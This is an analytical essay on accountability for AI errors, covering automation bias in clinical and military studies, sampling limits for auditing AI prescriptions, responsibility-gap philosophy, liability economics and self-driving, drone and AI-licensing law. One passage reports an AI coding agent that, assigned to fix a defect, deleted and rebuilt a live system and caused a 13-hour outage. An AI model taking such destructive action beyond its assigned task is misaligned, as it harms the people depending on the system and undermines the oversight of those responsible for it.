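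The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for doctors given sound advice and 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice in half their cases, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That difference probably understates the effect of flawed advice, because it averages over all the cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound advice, their scores fell by about 28 points on the others.

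Both groups had AI, so the trial does not show that doctors do worse with an imperfect AI than with none. An AI that is wrong half the time is also much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, since doctors would have less reason to look for them.

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make their checks reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they too got most of those mammograms wrong.

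The military evidence is more encouraging. Kahn and her co-authors gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. The figure was 9% for 702 young people from the general public who took the same test in 2022. When the advice is wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

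The cadets could check the advice against a picture, but an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike may have nothing to check it against. However, time pressure does not always increase automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Rejecting good advice is also dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* overrode a correct identification of an Iranian airliner before shooting it down.

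### Fewer mistakes overall

AI can reduce errors even when the people using it are poor at catching its mistakes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors, to work with or without a language model that flagged possible problems. Among the records experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days (2.2% with AI and 2.0% without).

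Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) evaluated an earlier version of the tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits. The AI removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 of them. It made potentially harmful recommendations in 115, and clinicians adopted 67 of those at least in part. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. The tool seems to have done more good than harm, but clinicians blocked fewer than half of its potentially harmful recommendations.

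Pathologists did better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where the same readers diagnosed samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Its help made the diagnosis less accurate in 32 readings and more accurate in a larger number.

These studies mostly compare professionals who have AI with professionals who do not. To measure what the human check adds, researchers also need to compare professionals using AI with the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that allow this comparison, the latest from 2026. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them. A doctor may contribute more in a real clinic, where she can examine the patient. Still, the trials give reason not to assume that her approval makes the AI's answer more accurate.

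Better tools can improve the check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors with AI training who used ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

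*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for misses and false alarms implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer can tolerate these false alarms because looking up a suspicious case takes minutes. A doctor often has no equally quick way to confirm a diagnosis, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify.

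### What a sample can show

If nobody can check every item well, a regulator can at least have reviewers examine some of them to estimate how often the AI errs. Suppose they examine *n* prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For 250 prescriptions, the bound is about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of prescriptions gives nearly the same answer.

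| Prescriptions reviewed, no errors found | Upper bound if reviewers spot every error | Upper bound if they spot half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Utah's pilots end their first review phases after 100 and 250 patients. With one prescription per patient, even a perfect record at that point could not rule out error rates of one in 34 and one in 84 prescriptions, respectively.

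The calculation assumes that every prescription has the same, independent risk of error, that later patients resemble the reviewed ones, and that the company does not change the software. These assumptions can easily fail. A clean record on 250 blood pressure renewals is weak evidence that the software handles blood thinners correctly, and a fault in how it reads one drug's label will recur every time that drug comes up.

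The assumption that reviewers spot every error looks weakest, given how many wrong answers doctors accepted in the trials. A regulator could reduce this problem by having reviewers decide each case before they see the AI's answer.

Sampling also does little for the individual patient. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 renewals a month, 100 of them harmful, and doctors later review a random 10%. They will examine about ten of the harmful renewals, which should be enough to reveal a problem with the system, but nobody will examine the other 90. If only five renewals are harmful, the sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them.

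Severe harms are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference in serious events in the Kenyan trial does not prove that the AI is equally safe. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### The responsibility gap and the crumple zone

Philosophers disagree about whom to blame for an error that nobody could have been expected to catch. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that a machine's operator or manufacturer is normally held responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from experience, its behaviour may change in ways that neither can predict, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

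His argument seems to demand too much foresight. A clinic can predict that its AI will get some renewals wrong, even if it cannot predict which ones, and people are often held responsible for risks they knowingly take. This is a good reason to hold the clinic responsible for using the AI, but a weaker reason to blame the doctor on duty for one particular renewal.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for their deaths. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control the choices it makes after they release it. The commander did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so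 he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

His argument for excusing the commander is weak if she knew of the weapon's fault, as the colonel knew of the fault in the clinic software. It is strongest when careful testing did not reveal the fault.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries that human operators will take too much of the blame for the failures of automated systems they barely control. She compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that they absorb blame and protect the system's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

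*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies her idea to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers had assigned Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to fix a defect, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system instead. Amazon attributed the 13-hour outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That criticism was fair but incomplete, because the company had also never extended its two-person approval rule to actions chosen by an AI.

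Matthias and Elish may be describing the same accident. There can be a responsibility gap because nobody fairly deserves the blame, and the operator may be blamed anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) add that there are several gaps, because blaming someone differs from making them explain what happened or getting them to prevent it next time. For example, an insurer could pay the rancher in full even if nobody could explain why the AI renewed her tablets.

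### Does accepting the job settle the matter?

One reply to Matthias is that people who accept a role can become responsible for things they do not control. A US Navy captain accepts "absolute" responsibility for the ship along with the rank, pay and authority of command. She knows she will have to answer for mistakes her crew makes while she is asleep. On this view, a doctor who agrees to sign an AI's prescriptions accepts responsibility for them, even if she cannot predict its errors.

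The reply works well for someone who can set conditions or decline the job, but less well for an employed doctor whose clinic introduces the software after hiring her, shows her only its summaries, and expects her to approve one renewal every thirty seconds or lose her job. She agreed to practise medicine and never agreed to supervise that queue. She also lacks the information, time and authority that Artzt and deVadoss require for real oversight. Medsker and Virmani would go further by having the system itself enforce her power to refuse.

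The doctor could resign, and perhaps she should if the queue is dangerous enough. But she may lose her livelihood, the next doctor will face the same queue, and a soldier in a similar position usually cannot resign. A ship's master has better protection because the owner is not allowed to overrule the master on safety, while an employed doctor may have no comparable right.

Having accepted the role, she still has a duty to report that the queue is unsafe, refuse to sign a renewal she knows is wrong, and explain her decisions to the medical board. It seems unfair to take away her licence for an error she had no realistic chance of finding, and the clinic that set the pace has a much weaker excuse.

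### How liability changes the incentive to check

Lawmakers also have to consider how a rule will affect behaviour before anyone is harmed. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to study an expert who can check an AI's advice and a firm that can make the AI more reliable.

Suppose the expert is a surgeon choosing between an operation and a safe drug. The operation is worth *V* to her. With probability *q* it is wrong for the patient, in which case it causes harm *H*, which is larger than *V*, and damages her reputation by *d*. The AI gives reliable advice with probability *ρ* and otherwise guesses, so it is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2. The surgeon can check the advice at a cost *k*, and the check exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. The firm can spend money to raise *ρ*, but she cannot see whether it has.

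If the surgeon is liable, she bears the full loss from a mistake, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. In the paper's example, with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, she checks a recommendation to operate if *ρ* is between about 14% and 89%. If *ρ* is lower, she chooses the drug. If *ρ* is higher, the AI is right about 95% of the time, and she operates without checking because a check would cost more than it saved. The firm invests nothing in reliability because it pays no damages and cannot charge extra for improvements nobody can see.

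If the firm is liable instead, it has a reason to invest in reliability. When the surgeon does not check, each percentage point of extra reliability saves the firm 0.03 in expected damages (*qH*/2 for a full unit of *ρ*). When she does check, it saves only 0.006, because she catches 80% of hallucinations and so removes 80% of the firm's incentive to prevent them. With the numbers above, however, she would never check, because the risk to her reputation is too small to outweigh the benefit of operating.

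| Who is liable | The expert's checking | The firm's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Efficient | None |
| AI firm | Often too little; sometimes too much if her reputation is at stake | Some, but less than ideal |
| AI firm if the expert checked, otherwise the expert | Too much | None once the AI is so reliable that she stops checking |
| Both, in shares | Improves as her share rises | Falls as her share rises |
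| Nobody | Only as much as her reputation requires | None |

De Chiara and colleagues find that, for risky decisions, making the expert liable can be better than making the firm liable, but only if it leads her to check the AI's work. She will do so only when the AI is moderately reliable and checking is effective enough to justify the effort. Once the AI is reliable enough, making the firm liable is always better. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

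The result depends heavily on the firm's investment being hidden from buyers. If buyers could see how reliable each AI was, they would pay more for a better one, and making the expert liable would produce the right amount of both checking and investment. This is a strong argument for publishing test results. The model also assumes that there is only one AI supplier, that the parties can pay any damages in full, and that the expert is free to refuse the AI and judges its reliability correctly.

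Automation bias makes that last assumption doubtful, and the doctor with thirty seconds for each renewal is not free to refuse. Liability would give her a reason to check but no extra time or skill. In the paper's example, if each check cost ten times as much, checking would not be worthwhile even if it exposed every hallucination. She would then not check even if she were liable, and the firm would still have no reason to improve its AI.

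## Laws that make a company answer instead of the human operator

The doctor with thirty seconds for each renewal may be blamed for mistakes she has little chance of finding. For self-driving cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a company answer to the regulator for how the car drives. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat need not check its driving and commits no offence if it runs a red light.

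Under section 1, a car travels "autonomously" only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only when somebody watches the road therefore fails the test for authorisation, and that person remains the driver.

### The company, the user and the operator

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or individual with general responsibility for keeping it driving safely and legally. The entity must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties or redress. The department suggests that a bank balance, insurance or an overdraft might be enough evidence of this. The overdraft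 seems the weakest of these, because a bank can usually withdraw it just when the company gets into trouble.

The *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised feature is driving. She must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. She may watch a film on the car's built-in screen but may not use her phone.

A robotaxi or delivery van may have no user-in-charge, in which case anyone inside is a passenger. A *licensed operator* oversees the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, such as a taxi that stops on a level crossing.

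### Who answers for a traffic offence

Suppose a self-driving car breaks the speed limit while taking its owner home. Under section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act, the owner commits no offence, and the company isn't guilty of speeding either. The car "commits a traffic infraction", meaning it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. The regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary person's state of mind, so it never has to attribute knowledge or intent to the software.

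The regulator can then fine the self-driving entity, order it to prevent similar infractions, or make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which may cover every car of that type.

If the car needs the nurse to drive, it issues a *transition demand*, which gives her a set period to take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period, and she keeps her immunity. The Act does not say how long the period must be. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems requires at least ten seconds, and the department has asked whether Britain should set a similar minimum. Ten seconds could be too short for someone absorbed in a film, and the imaginary ship's master needed forty seconds to work out what her software had misread.

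If the nurse takes over at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone and brakes promptly, she commits no offence, because the car caused the problem and she drove as a careful driver would. If she continues at 38 for another mile, she is speeding. If she ignores the demand, she loses her immunity when the period ends, even if she never touches the wheel. She regains it only for an offence that results from the car failing to deal safely with her not responding, for example by swerving onto the pavement instead of stopping.

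| Moment of the offence | User-in-charge | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The system is driving, before or during the transition period | Not liable for how the car drives | The self-driving entity faces fines, orders or loss of authorisation |
| She has taken control | Liable for her own driving, but not for what a careful driver could not have avoided | The self-driving entity answers for what the car did before the handover |
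| The period has ended and she has not taken control | Liable, unless the car dealt unsafely with her failure to respond | The self-driving entity may also face sanctions while the system is engaged |
| There is no user-in-charge | Nobody has this role | The self-driving entity answers, unless the operator's breach of its own duties wholly caused the infraction |

A nurse who relies on the immunity in court must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Her best evidence will often be the car's log, which may be held by a company that has reasons to dispute her account. The government can make rules requiring companies to share such data, but if those rules are weak, the immunity may protect her much less.

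She still has to pay tolls and is responsible for where the car is parked if she leaves it there. She also loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself in places or conditions it isn't authorised for.

An injured pedestrian can claim compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective, though the rancher might have to.

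The 2024 Act reserves criminal punishment mainly for companies and people who mislead the regulator about safety. The government may require a company to nominate an individual responsible for its safety information. If the information is false, that individual is guilty too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years. Anyone who destroys safety records to keep them from the regulator can face fourteen years if the records would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. The nominated individual vouches for the company's safety evidence much as a lawyer vouches for a brief by signing it, but the evidence covers a whole fleet rather than each journey.

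### The main provisions are not yet in force

The nurse's immunity does not yet protect anyone. As of 11 June 2026, the official text of the Automated Vehicles Act still listed the provisions on authorisation and operators as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, based on the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the statement in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

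Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but the section on civil sanctions for breaking them did not, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. A company that wants to carry passengers in London also needs Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that no company had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe by October.

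### Drones without an individual pilot in command

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a similar shift for drones. Its current rules for small drones, known as Part 107, make a certified remote pilot directly responsible for each flight. The proposed Part 108 would cover flights beyond the operator's sight, at up to 400 feet and with drones of up to 1,320 pounds, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), and the operating company would hold the approval. Lower-risk work such as parcel delivery would need a permit, with limits on the drones' weight, the size of the fleet and the population density of the area below, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Riskier operations would need a certificate.

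The company would have to designate an operations supervisor responsible for safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). A flight coordinator would oversee the flights themselves. According to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*, the supervisor would qualify through training or experience, without an FAA certificate. The FAA can revoke a pilot's certificate after a dangerous flight, but because this supervisor would have no certificate, the agency's main threat would presumably be to act against the company's permit.

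The proposal would also shift some of the duty to avoid collisions onto pilots outside the company. In some airspace, pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. That seems hard on the pilot of an old aeroplane, who may not be able to see a small drone in time. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026.

The final text is not yet available, so the duties of the company and its supervisor could still change. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and that a White House office has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026. The FAA missed the 7 December deadline set by Congress, according to Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

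### A traffic notice for the manufacturer

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. An officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers.

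The *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to send the DMV an officer's notice of noncompliance, or 24 hours if the officer reports a danger to others. The state therefore relies on the company to forward evidence against itself, but a company that fails to do so may lose its permit.

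The notice carries no immediate fine, according to the law firm West Coast Trial Lawyers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem. A small fine would mean little to a large technology company, so the threat to its permit matters more. But that threat is credible only if the DMV is willing to take popular robotaxis off the road.

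A manufacturer must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply for a permit to operate commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. For heavy vehicles, each stage is 500,000 miles. The manufacturer must also submit a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

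### Could the same approach work for other reserved acts?

The British Act combines six conditions, most of which also appear in California's rules and the FAA's proposal. The system works only within a defined domain, such as certain roads in certain weather. The state approves it beforehand. A solvent company takes responsibility for it and keeps records, somebody investigates incidents, and the state can withdraw its permission.

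| Condition | Prescribing | Legal work | Audit opinion | Ship command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | Feasible for listed drugs and stable patients | Feasible for simple debt claims, not for most contested cases | Difficult, because fraud and disputed estimates can arise anywhere | Feasible for a set route, weather and functions |
| Prior approval | Feasible through clinical trials | Feasible for routine steps | Feasible for tools, difficult for the opinion itself | Flag states already certify ships |
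| Solvent company | Regulators could require insurance | English law firms already carry it | Few firms could pay for a very large failure | Owners usually carry it, though the law may limit what they owe |
| Records | Good logs, but often incomplete patient histories | Good, but some are confidential to the client | Firms already keep audit files | The MASS Code recommends keeping data for at least 30 days |
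| Incident investigation | Weak, because harm can look like ordinary illness | Weak, because a good case can also lose | Established, but often years late | Established |
| Withdrawal of permission | Feasible if patients have another prescriber | Feasible if another lawyer can take over | Difficult for the largest firms | Feasible in port, dangerous in mid-voyage |

Ship command meets these conditions best, yet the MASS Code still requires a human master. One good reason is that a ship in a storm may be hours from shelter or help, whereas a car in difficulty can usually stop at the roadside. The master may also have to rescue people from another vessel, and no owner can plan a rescue into a route.

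For prescribing, the main weakness is that problems are hard to detect. A police officer can see a car run a red light, but if the rancher's heart stops, her doctors may blame heart disease and never look at the AI's renewal. Regulators would need to compare the AI's prescriptions with hospital and death records. Utah's temporary waivers already limit what the AI may do and require monthly reports, but they depend heavily on the company noticing problems.

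A company could take over simple debt claims more easily than general litigation. Opponents have good reason to look for a false citation or a missed deadline, but they will not point out a winning argument that the software overlooked, and the client may never learn of it.

Removing the individual partner would make audits harder to regulate, even though the audit firm is already legally the auditor. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a company has set aside enough for its losses, so a regulator has no agreed answer to test software against. The threat to withdraw a firm's permission to audit is also less credible. Since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, four firms have audited most large companies, and closing another would leave many of those companies looking for an auditor. A regulator can exclude one partner without causing that problem, as Peter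 Meehan's case shows.

### Licensing the AI system

Some reformers would license the software itself. Bressman and colleagues, in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, consider licensing clinical AI much as human clinicians are licensed. Software cannot own anything, so its developer or the hospital using it would have to hold the assets and insurance. Discipline would mean restricting or suspending a particular version.

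Suspending a dangerous system protects patients even if it deters nobody, which critics overlook when they object that a program cannot fear suspension. The owner also loses revenue. Suspension can stop every copy at once, whereas striking off a careless doctor removes only one prescriber, but thousands of patients might then need another prescriber on the same day. Critics also object that patients may learn little about a new version from the licence for the previous one. This is harder to answer, because retesting every update will delay safety fixes, but a regulator that never retests will soon be licensing software it has not examined.

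### Licensing the organisation

A state could instead license the organisation that deploys the AI, as the British Act does with operators of driverless vehicles. English law already lets companies owned by non-lawyers provide legal services under a licence. The company holds the assets, and the SRA can fine it up to £250 million, impose new conditions on it or close it. The company must still have a lawyer as head of legal practice.

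Critics worry that a company will treat fines as a business cost and press its staff to put profit before clients. Many American states restrict companies from practising medicine or employing doctors for this reason. Licensing the company still seems the most practical option, because the company has the money to compensate victims and the power to change or switch off the system. But licensing works better if someone inside the company also faces personal consequences, such as the individual a self-driving company may have to nominate.

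### Making the AI a legal person

The most radical proposal would make the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter, and the Commission did not adopt it.

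An AI with legal personhood would need money to pay victims, so its developer, owner or users would have to give it a fund or buy it insurance. A court could seize the fund or order the system's deletion, but deletion would achieve little if the developer could start an identical copy under another name.

Making an AI system itself liable could leave victims with little to collect, because a copy of a program that has just injured someone may be worth almost nothing. Supporters can point to *The China*, where the ship itself was liable, but a ship is often valuable. In *Of, for, and by the people*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warn that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. For example, a clinic could put its prescribing AI in charge of a small fund and leave patients to sue the fund.

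On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

One reply to Leo's objection is that companies are legal persons too, yet the law can still punish their managers. The objection is strongest if the AI would replace a person or company as the defendant. If the developer and clinic remained fully liable and the AI's fund only added to what victims could claim, responsibility would be no harder to trace than it is now. But compulsory insurance could provide the same money without making the AI a legal person.
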